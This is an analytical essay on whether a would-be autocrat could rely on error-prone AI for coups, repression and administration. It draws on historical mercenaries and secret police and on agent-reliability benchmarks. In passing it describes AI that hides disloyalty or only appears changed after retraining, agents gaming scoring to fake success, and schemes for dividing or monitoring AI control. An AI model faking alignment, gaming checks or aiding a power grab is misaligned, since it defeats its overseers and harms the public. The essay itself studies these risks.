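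The model leaves out the option of joining the enemy, as Sforza did. It assumes that the general is ruined if the outside threat wins. Soldiers who expect the next government to employ them have much less reason to save the current one. An AI system may be in that position, because a new government could take it over.

The logic carries over only to an AI that has aims of its own and weighs its chances. Such an AI might cooperate for as long as it and the ruler had a common enemy. If it also analyzed the ruler's intelligence reports, it would know more than the ruler about how serious the enemy was, which is what makes a guard dangerous. An outside threat would not make an AI more reliable if its only problem was making errors, such as a drone confusing vans with trucks.

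### Which of the old safeguards work on machines

**Pay.** Soldiers who are owed money have a reason to stay, as long as they expect to get it. After Carthage's first war with Rome, its unpaid mercenaries lost that expectation and revolted. An AI draws no wages, so the ruler has nothing to withhold. Delaying payment to the company that supplies the AI affects whether the company keeps the service running, but not how the model responds to orders.

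**Hostages and fear.** Florence's guarantors were a mild form of hostage. Venice gave its captains land, citizenship and pensions that extended to their families. Leeson and Piano interpret this as turning foreigners into citizens, but it also put a captain's home and relatives within the government's reach. Venice executed its commander Carmagnola in 1432 because, according to Machiavelli, it dared neither to keep him nor to let him go.

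A ruler can threaten to delete an AI, but the threat can only influence a system whose aims deletion would frustrate. Such a system is also the most likely to be disloyal, and the threat might teach it to hide its disloyalty better or act sooner. Retraining is a more useful power, and no Renaissance employer of mercenaries had anything like it. A ruler who controls the training can try to change the AI's aims, though the AI may only learn to appear changed.

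**Outsiders.** An AI system has no family or hometown among the people it might be ordered to attack, so it comes closer than any earlier force to the ideal foreign guard. But it usually still depends on its maker, whereas a Varangian had left his king behind. Gunitsky thinks the engineers who maintain a ruler's AI could become a new palace guard, and points out that most autocracies will have to rent advanced AI from abroad. A foreign government could therefore cut off a ruler's AI everywhere on the same day, which it could not do with mercenaries, although they often deserted. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the end of the month.

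**Rival units.** Machiavelli observed that Florence was safer from the Sforza family because a rival band of mercenaries, the Bracceschi, always opposed them, and each watched the other. Research that McMahon and Slantchev review finds that parallel forces make coups rarer and less likely to succeed. Keeping rival forces is also risky, because elites who see a ruler taking precautions against them may strike first, and the feud between Wagner and Russia's regular army ended in a mutiny.

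Buying AI from rival companies is the closest equivalent to hiring rival mercenaries. It is probably the safeguard that carries over best, since it protects against a loyalty planted by one supplier and, less well, against errors the systems share. But the Bracceschi and the Sforza were enemies who competed for work, so each had a motive to report the other. Two AI systems have no such motive unless someone trains them to look for each other's faults. Buying from rivals also doesn't prevent refusals if every supplier has trained its models to decline to help with a coup.

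**Divided command.** Venice preferred to put foreign generals in charge of its own citizens, because a Venetian general who won battles might have used his fame to take over the government, while a foreigner had no place in its councils. Florence hired some very large units after losing a battle to Hawkwood in 1369. In its next war, about five years later, it relied mostly on small ones because it feared the damage to the army if a large one deserted.

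Software makes this kind of division easy. A designer can let one system select targets, another move the vehicles and a third release the weapons, and can route every message between them through one channel. McMahon and Slantchev note that human armies fight slowly and clumsily when rulers make it hard for their commanders to coordinate, and divided machines would lose some effectiveness too. The central channel also becomes a target for anyone trying to seize control. A lawful government can divide command in the same way. If it has already split control of its machines among several offices, a would-be ruler has to win over or deceive the people in each of them, which brings back the need for accomplices.

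## How repressive states worked through shirking officials

Dictatorships have controlled millions of people, sometimes for decades, even when their clerks, informers and policemen neglected their duties, stole from the budget and reported successes that never happened. Unlike a mercenary captain or palace guard, these officials could rarely bring down the ruler. A would-be ruler might therefore also manage with unreliable AI, if it failed in ways that those states could tolerate.

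### The ruler's principal–agent problem

A principal–agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them, but the agent has different interests and does work that is hard to observe. A homeowner can see that a builder has put up a wall, but not how much cement is in it. Economists call it moral hazard if the builder skimps on cement because nobody can check.

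Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (2018) models two kinds of moral hazard in the agencies that keep a ruler's opponents from organizing. Security agents can engage in politics, using their influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler, or in corruption, enriching themselves without reducing the ruler's share, as when a police chief extorts money from shopkeepers. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive and the agents are better off when the agents can engage only in politics than when they can choose between the two. Corruption distorts the agents' incentive to prevent threats, perhaps because a police chief who lives off shopkeepers can hope to do so under the next government too.

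The ruler also has to reward agents for work they could later be tried for. Scott Tyson, who studied this relationship in *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018), regards the form of the reward as a central question. According to the University of Rochester's *Game theorist Scott Tyson puzzles over what makes autocrats successful*, it could be money, a say in policy or a reorganization of the government. The agents have to believe the ruler's promise, but a ruler may break it once the danger has passed, and a fallen ruler can't keep it.

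Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, show how theft can weaken a regime that spends heavily on security. The ruler gives the agent a budget *B*. The agent spends *S* on security and keeps the rest. The regime survives with probability *αS*, where *α* is the agent's competence. If it falls, the agent loses a fraction *γ* of the stolen money, while the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. The agent chooses *S* to maximize

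(*B* − *S*)(1 − *γ* + *γαS*),

which gives

*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

or zero if that is negative. Even an agent who would lose everything steals half the budget, because an agent who stole nothing would have nothing to protect.

Suppose the ruler has wealth of 1, knows that *α* is 1, and wants to maximize the chance of survival multiplied by the wealth left after security spending. If the agent would lose all the stolen money, the best security budget is 0.5 and the regime survives 25% of the time. If a fifth of the money is safe abroad, the best budget rises by a quarter, to 0.625, but the chance of survival falls by a quarter, to 18.75%.

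A machine that stole nothing would spend the whole budget on security. In this model, it could be half as competent as an agent who would lose everything and still protect the ruler equally well. That is a strong argument for tolerating error-prone AI, but the people who buy and maintain the machines can still steal. The model also reduces competence to one number, so it doesn't capture the difference between a machine that makes small mistakes every day and one that fails only during an uprising.

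### Who did the dirty work in Argentina

Secret police are especially hard to supervise because they work in secret, have a lot of independence, and are experts in deception. Yet Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, found that underachievers dominated the secret police in Argentina's last dictatorship. They studied Intelligence Battalion 601, an army unit that directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983.

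Scharpf and Gläßel matched a government list of the battalion's members to the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these officers, 152 served in the battalion. They then estimated how class rank was related to serving in the battalion, allowing for differences in army branch, age, training and the literacy rate of the officer's home province. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated at the bottom.

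They attribute this to the officers' stalled careers. The army retired officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor grades rarely got the advanced training that led to the top ranks. Secret police work was exhausting and carried a stigma, so successful officers had little reason to want it, but it gave officers facing early retirement a chance to prove their commitment. Joining seems to have helped their careers, since members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than officters with similar class ranks from the same cohorts. Members with poor grades were also more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings and killings.

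Class rank explains only a small part of who joined, and most officers at the bottom of their class never did. Officers could ask for a posting, but the general staff decided, so the data can't fully separate the officers' ambitions from the army's choices. Rulers may also prefer mediocre agents because able ones are more dangerous to them. The German broadcaster DW compared the finding with Hannah Arendt's view that Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations to the Nazi death camps, was a typical bureaucrat who cared little about ideology. Historians who later studied Eichmann's writings concluded that he was a convinced Nazi, so careerism doesn't explain every such official.

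Poor grades also don't show that an officer shirked. Battalion 601's officers may have been mediocre, but they had strong reasons to obey. Argentina is therefore evidence that a regime can terrorize people with agents of limited ability, not that agents who dodged their orders would have served the junta equally well.

### Denunciations, quotas and conformity

In Würzburg, fewer than 30 officials of the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, covered a district of about 840,000 people. Robert Gellately's *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) uses surviving files from Würzburg to examine 175 cases against people suspected of friendships or sexual relationships with Jews. More than half began with a tip from the public, and hardly any began with the Gestapo's own surveillance. Many informers across Germany had private motives, such as a quarrel with a neighbor or a spouse.

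Repressive states could work even when their officials missed a great deal, because ordinary people did much of the watching. But this worked better against some targets than others. Eric Johnson's *Nazi Terror* (1999) found that the Gestapo was much more active against Communists and other organized opponents, using paid informers and brutal interrogations. Denunciations also require a public willing to help the police. A usurper whom most people regard as illegitimate may get few of them, and would then have to find opponents some other way.

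In July 1937 Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, issued Order No. 00447 against "anti-Soviet elements". It limited how many people each region could shoot or send to camps, with totals of about 76,000 and 193,000. Local officers looked for victims in files on former wealthy peasants, priests and people with old convictions, and beat many of them until they confessed. Panels of three officials approved the sentences, sometimes hundreds in a sitting, without seeing the accused. Regional chiefs who wanted to look zealous asked Moscow for higher limits and usually got them. By the time the operation ended in November 1938, the panels had condemned about 387,000 people to death, five times the original limit.

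Officials with a quota don't have to decide who is dangerous, which is difficult. Moscow could check a count from thousands of miles away, and an officer who found a real conspirator got no more credit than one who arrested a harmless farmer. The order required so little judgment that poorly educated officers could carry it out.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose members could decline to kill. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from the Hamburg area. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to kill most of the Jews in the Polish village of Józefów and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen men accepted. Others dropped out once the shooting began, hid or deliberately missed, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept shooting to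 the end. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

The men who stepped out suffered no serious punishment, so fear of their superiors can't explain why so few did. Browning stresses conformity, since a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and looked weak. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records but blamed antisemitism. Most of the evidence comes from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to play down their enthusiasm. Their victims were also foreigners whom years of propaganda had taught them to despise, so the 80% is weak evidence of whether soldiers would shoot their fellow citizens.

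Commanders then changed the work to suit the men. In later operations, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, while the battalion mostly rounded people up and forced them onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning found that this division of labor made the killing easier for the policemen to bear. A ruler who can't make servants more reliable can sometimes give them tasks they are less likely to fail at.

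### Why terror tolerates wrong victims

Regimes like these could make a huge number of mistakes because terror also works on people whom the police never arrest. Suppose someone would gain *g* by opposing the regime and lose *L* if it punished them. The regime punishes opponents with probability *q* and people who do nothing with probability *f*. Fear deters this person if

(*q* − *f*)*L* > *g*.

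Let *L* be 20 times *g*, *q* be 10% and *f* be 2%. The left side is then 1.6*g*, so the person stays quiet even though the police miss nine opponents in ten. In a city of 100,000 people with 1,000 opponents, the police would punish 100 opponents and 1,980 people who had done nothing. The terror would still keep opponents quiet even though about 95% of its victims were innocent.

Its error tolerance has a limit, though. If *f* rises to 6%, the left side falls to 0.8*g*, and staying quiet no longer protects people enough to be worthwhile. Terror can also damage the economy that pays for it. Sun's *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* models when autocrats are most likely to repress indiscriminately to keep opponents from mobilizing, and considers how this affects people's participation in the economy. Stalin stopped the mass operations in November 1938 and blamed the NKVD for their excesses.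 Its former chief, Nikolai Yezhov, was among the officers later shot.

A usurper could therefore terrorize a population with AI that is bad at finding opponents, as long as it is somewhat better than chance and people believe that it is. If they thought it chose victims at random, they would have no reason to think avoiding opposition would protect them.

### False reports and blind rulers

Officials who are afraid of their superiors tend to send them good news. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain on the basis of these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Many officials were competing to please Mao Zedong, so the disaster did not require anyone to oppose him.

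Citizens also hide their discontent. Repression can make a ruler less secure because the ruler then knows less about how unhappy the public is, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines when this happens and how a ruler might escape it.

Local officials can also use what they know to disobey without getting caught. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) calls a protest ungovernable if officials can't control it with the tactics they have. It points out that local officials often know better than the ruler which protests are ungovernable, and that this gives them an opportunity to defy orders. An official who sympathizes with the protesters can do nothing and then claim that nothing would have worked, and the ruler can't tell this disloyalty from an honest failure.

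Many of these weaknesses stay hidden until the ruler needs the whole security apparatus at once. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts expected it to win quickly because of its military budget and equipment. Dragu and Gieczewski blame the Russian army's poor performance on pervasive corruption. They add that subordinates in autocracies hide failures because they fear harsh punishment, so rulers receive good news that is useless in a crisis.

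East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, grew throughout the 1980s and became the largest in the world relative to population. On October 8, 1989, its minister ordered local offices to begin the mass arrests they had planned. The local offices ignored him, according to Dragu and Gieczewski, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The staff had spied diligently for decades, but nobody could tell from that whether they would carry out the arrests.

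The strength of the opposition probably helps explain the timing of such failures. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* uses a simple model to show that repression, like a coup, can become a coordination problem once opposition is strong enough. When opposition is weak, a secret policeman doesn't have to guess whether his colleagues will obey.

### AI that watches officials and AI that replaces them

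AI could help a ruler deal with shirking officials either by monitoring them more closely or by doing their jobs. Gunitsky describes a Chinese monitoring system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases. It flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

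Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. That is plausible, but we can't judge its accuracy without knowing how many of the 8,700 officials it flagged were guilty and how many guilty officials it missed. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system was poor at explaining its conclusions and that people had to check them. An official might have objected to it because it exposed corruption, because it flagged innocent people, or both.

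Civil servants' ability to stall also protects the public. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials can resist abuses of state power because politicians can't fully observe what they believe or do. AI is making officials easier to observe by combining records once held in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa wants the laws that protect officials' independence updated in response. The danger is greatest in an executive coup, because a head of government who is dismantling the constitution has to work through an existing civil service and already has access to its records.

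AI that only watches officials may not need to be nearly as reliable as AI that replaces them. By the inequality above, if being punished is 20 times as bad for an official as shirking is good, a system that catches one shirker in ten could be enough to deter the rest, as long as few honest officials are punished. An AI that did the official's own work correctly only one time in ten would be useless. A person can also review each alert before anyone acts on it, so each accusation is a bounded task with a check.

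But watching officials helps a ruler less than replacing them would. Officials soon learn what the monitoring system measures, and it is easier to record when someone arrived at work than whether they tried to find a dissident. As Scharpf and Gläßel note, monitoring doesn't change what subordinates want. Because the officials keep their jobs, they can still act together against the system, as they did in China.

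The threat of punishment also weakens when the ruler most needs it. An official who expects the ruler to lose power by morning has little reason to fear an alert that nobody will act on. A monitoring system could have shown the Stasi's leaders which local offices were ignoring the order to make arrests, but they would still have needed someone to enforce that order.

Some governments already talk about replacing officials with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These statements express ambition and don't show that AI can do the work. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't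 exist, and was pleased that they need no salary and can't be arrested. In 2022 a Russian television employee ran onto the set with an antiwar sign. A synthetic anchor can't do that, but reading a script on air is an easy job to automate.

Replacing officials also leaves the ruler dependent on the engineers whom Gunitsky compares to a palace guard. They could strike a deal with a challenger and then delay alerts by a few hours or let a camera feed fail at the right moment. The ruler might find this harder to detect than shirking by officials because the work is so technical. The Russian government seems to recognize how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

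### Shirkers who repair bad orders

A machine that makes as many errors as a human official may still be less useful, because people who neglect some orders often correct others. Soviet factories depended on fixers who broke the rules by trading favors for parts that the official plan had failed to supply. The planned economy would have worked even worse without them. Employees in a work-to-rule strike slow down an organization just by following its rules exactly, because much ordinary work depends on people ignoring instructions that make no sense.

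Suppose a human official and an AI each carry out 90% of their orders. Some of the orders the human ignored may have been mistakes, such as an instruction to arrest a man who died last year or to cut power to a district that contains the army's headquarters. The AI may have carried those orders out. The two would be equally reliable if we count only the orders they obeyed, but the human would have done the ruler much less harm.

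Historians can't easily tell how much repressive states benefited from their officials' disobedience. Archives preserve the orders and the complaints about officials who disobeyed them, but an official who quietly fixed a foolish order had good reason not to write it down. Unrecorded disobedience may therefore have helped regimes survive.

Some kinds of work depend less on officials fixing bad orders. Stalin's quotas for arrests and executions needed almost no fixing, because Moscow didn't much care whether the victims were guilty, so a machine could have filled them blindly. Collecting taxes, feeding cities and supplying an army depend more on such fixes, because a bad order can hurt the ruler as much as the public.

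Human judgment could also work against the ruler. The officers in Seoul who stalled on the way to the election commission used the same discretion that lets a sensible clerk set aside an absurd instruction. A ruler might hope that AI would use such discretion only in helpful ways. Language models are better suited to this than older software because they can question a strange order or look for another way to achieve its purpose. But an AI that departs from its instructions has to judge correctly what the ruler would have wanted, which requires alignment.

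## What measurements of AI agents show about their reliability

AI agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers have tested them mostly on software tasks, and no public test measures how well they run a tax office or guard a palace. Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago, but their consistency has improved much less.

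### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task, so the horizon measures how difficult its tasks can be, not how long it can work alone.

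Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each task to the agent six times. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

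In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recent doublings have taken about four months.

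The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. According to a METR report summarized in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models of February and March 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking.

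These numbers are rough. The 12-hour estimate has a range of 5 to 61 hours, and the 80% figure could be anywhere from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR has few very long tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

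By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The time horizons of the best models in late 2026 are therefore probably well past 12 hours, but nobody can say precisely how far.

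### From even odds to 99%

A would-be ruler would want AI agents to have much better than even odds of carrying out most orders. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants the figure has to infer it from the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

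Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible shape. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. If *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the 50% horizon, then

success = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

The 50% horizon, *H*, works like the half-life of a radioactive element, because an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *H*. In the version that Forethought published, Ord suggests that this happens because a task may consist of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. If *H* is 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 16 × log₂(1/0.99), or 0.23 hours. So an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

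Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts new evidence that every model tested becomes less likely to fail as a task continues. The revised formula is

success = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)*ᵏ*),

where *k* = 1 gives the original model and a smaller *k* means that more of the failures come early. AI agents have a *k* of about 0.6, which has changed little as models improved. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, it is about 0.37. The table applies the formula to agents and people who all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

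| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 14 minutes | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The revision shortens the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. It also fits METR's measurements from early 2026 better. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, while the revised model predicts 1.8 hours and the original predicts 3.9 hours.

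METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the revised formula and, Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data can't show which is right, so Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with short tasks. It analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a person needs is a very weak predictor of how hard a task is for AI. The 14 minutes is within that range, so an agent that is 99% reliable on 14-minute tasks might do nearly as well on half-hour ones, and one that falls short might also do so on three-minute ones.

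As the last column of the table shows, people with the same 50% horizon as an AI fail more often than it does on short tasks and less often on long ones. METR's contractors were new to each task, so an experienced official would probably do better. Still, a ruler who replaced people with agents of the same horizon might get fewer mistakes in routine work but more failures in long assignments.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

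An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. In 2024, Yao and colleagues released τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, along with a measure called pass^*k*. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, then

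pass^*k* = average of *pᵏ*.

Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can differ in pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts. If one agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, its average pass^8 is 80%. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. When τ-bench came out, the leading model, GPT-4o, had a pass^8 below 25% on retail tasks.

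A ruler would have to manage these two agents differently. The ruler could test the first one to find the tasks it can't do, and give those to people. The second one's failures are unpredictable, but trying again usually works. Real agents fail in both ways. According to METR, on tasks near its time horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

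A short run of successes doesn't show that an agent is highly reliable. If an agent succeeds in ten attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 99%, at the same confidence level, would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate reliability from ability. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and handling files. The other set was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, as the rest contained errors. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, deliberately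 made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Part of the explanation is how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes. For each task they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% on every task scores 0.36 both before and after, although it has become far more useful. The consistency score can therefore stay flat while agents improve in ways a ruler would care about.

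But the models' behavior also varies more from run to run than one might expect. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

The AI agents tested coped well when a tool broke, but some did noticeably worse when researchers merely rephrased the instructions. In a bureaucracy run by such agents, two ministers who gave the same order in different words might get different results.

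A ruler might also want agents to pass doubtful cases to a person. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, they are no better than older models at telling which of their attempts failed, and some of the newest are worse. An agent that correctly puts its success rate at 80% is little help in deciding which cases a person should review if it can't tell which 20% it got wrong.

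Newer models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks or whether the agents shared their users' goals. They caution that an agent with different goals could still score high, so the scores are evidence of how competent the agents are, but not of whether they are loyal.

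### Real work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure agents on their own researchers' work, which is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

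Agents that can do such tasks don't always do them dependably. OpenAI released more data in November, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A would-be ruler who knew only the average success rate would have little idea which tasks were safe to delegate to agents.

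*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam extrapolated METR's results to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

The comparison is shaky because the 26.7 hours comes from a general index of AI ability rather than a direct measurement by METR. Some tasks that researchers assign may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. But even if these problems had inflated the gap tenfold, the benchmark horizon would still be 13 times as long as OpenAI's. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

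There is a similar gap in work that requires judgment. For METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

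### False successes and unexpected failures

METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs they examined on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR checks for agents that exploit the scoring and corrects their results. A ruler's officials might not check as carefully, and an agent that seeks reward has an incentive to produce work that only looks finished.

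Long tasks also give agents more opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. It failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. A would-be ruler who relied on the earlier tests would not have foreseen these failures either.

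### How much of this applies to a power grab

Most benchmarks have a clear goal, and a failed attempt wastes only some computing power. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, a computer can score them, and nobody tries to make the agent fail. A person who orders troops into a capital can't return the city to its earlier state and try again, and may not know for days whether the order worked.

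METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Benchmark horizons therefore probably overstate how well agents would do the open-ended parts of a power grab. They are a better guide to work such as sorting records or searching for weaknesses in software, where the goal is clear and someone can check the results.

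A ruler could try to make up for unreliable agents by splitting their work into shorter tasks, but this helps only if the checks are good. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 0.6, the ruler might divide a 16-hour job into 16 one-hour parts, each for a fresh copy. By the revised formula, each part has an 88% chance of success, but the chance that all 16 succeed is only 12%, compared with 50% for doing the job in one piece. Splitting lowers the odds because each copy has to get through the early period, when failures are most common.

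If the ruler notices every failed part and orders one more attempt, the chance of finishing the job rises to 78%. But the agents tested by Luo and colleagues noticed only 61% of their own wrong solutions. If the ruler notices failures at that rate, the chance rises only to 39%, and splitting the job is still worse than leaving it whole.

This example assumes that part of a long job is like a separate task of the same length, and that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Both assumptions are doubtful. METR chooses long tasks that don't divide easily, such as repairing a system in which each fix reveals another fault. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so some retries would be useless. The assumptions are most reasonable for large collections of small jobs, such as a thousand one-hour problems, which METR wouldn't count as a long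 task.

If the trend continues, a ruler who can wait will have more reliable agents, though error rates fall more slowly than horizons grow. If the 50% horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year. With *k* at 0.6, the failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from about 12% to 4% in that time. Reaching 1% would take about two years from the start, compared with about eight months if Ord's original model were right.

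Those dates depend on benchmark progress carrying over to the ruler's tasks. Naam finds that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, agents could become very reliable on tasks with automatic checks well before anyone could trust them with work that only a person can judge.

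## Surveillance, propaganda and administration with error-prone AI

Surveillance, propaganda and administration consist of many small cases, so they can still work despite scattered errors. They are therefore the areas where AI that only does short tasks as told is most likely to be good enough for a would-be ruler, provided its errors stay scattered in practice.

### Ten threats in a million people

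Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot reliably warn an autocrat about unknown opponents, because real opponents are rare. They imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. Take that to mean that it flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It then flags

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 threats and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

The system catches nearly every threat, but only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. For half of its alerts to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 innocent people.

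Such systems typically give each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. A lower threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma's severity depends on how accurate the system is. The table compares the 99% system with a 90% accurate one as the police raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. It assumes that the scores of innocent people and of threats follow separate bell curves of the same width.

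| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught by the 99% system (of 10) | Threats caught by the 90% system (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

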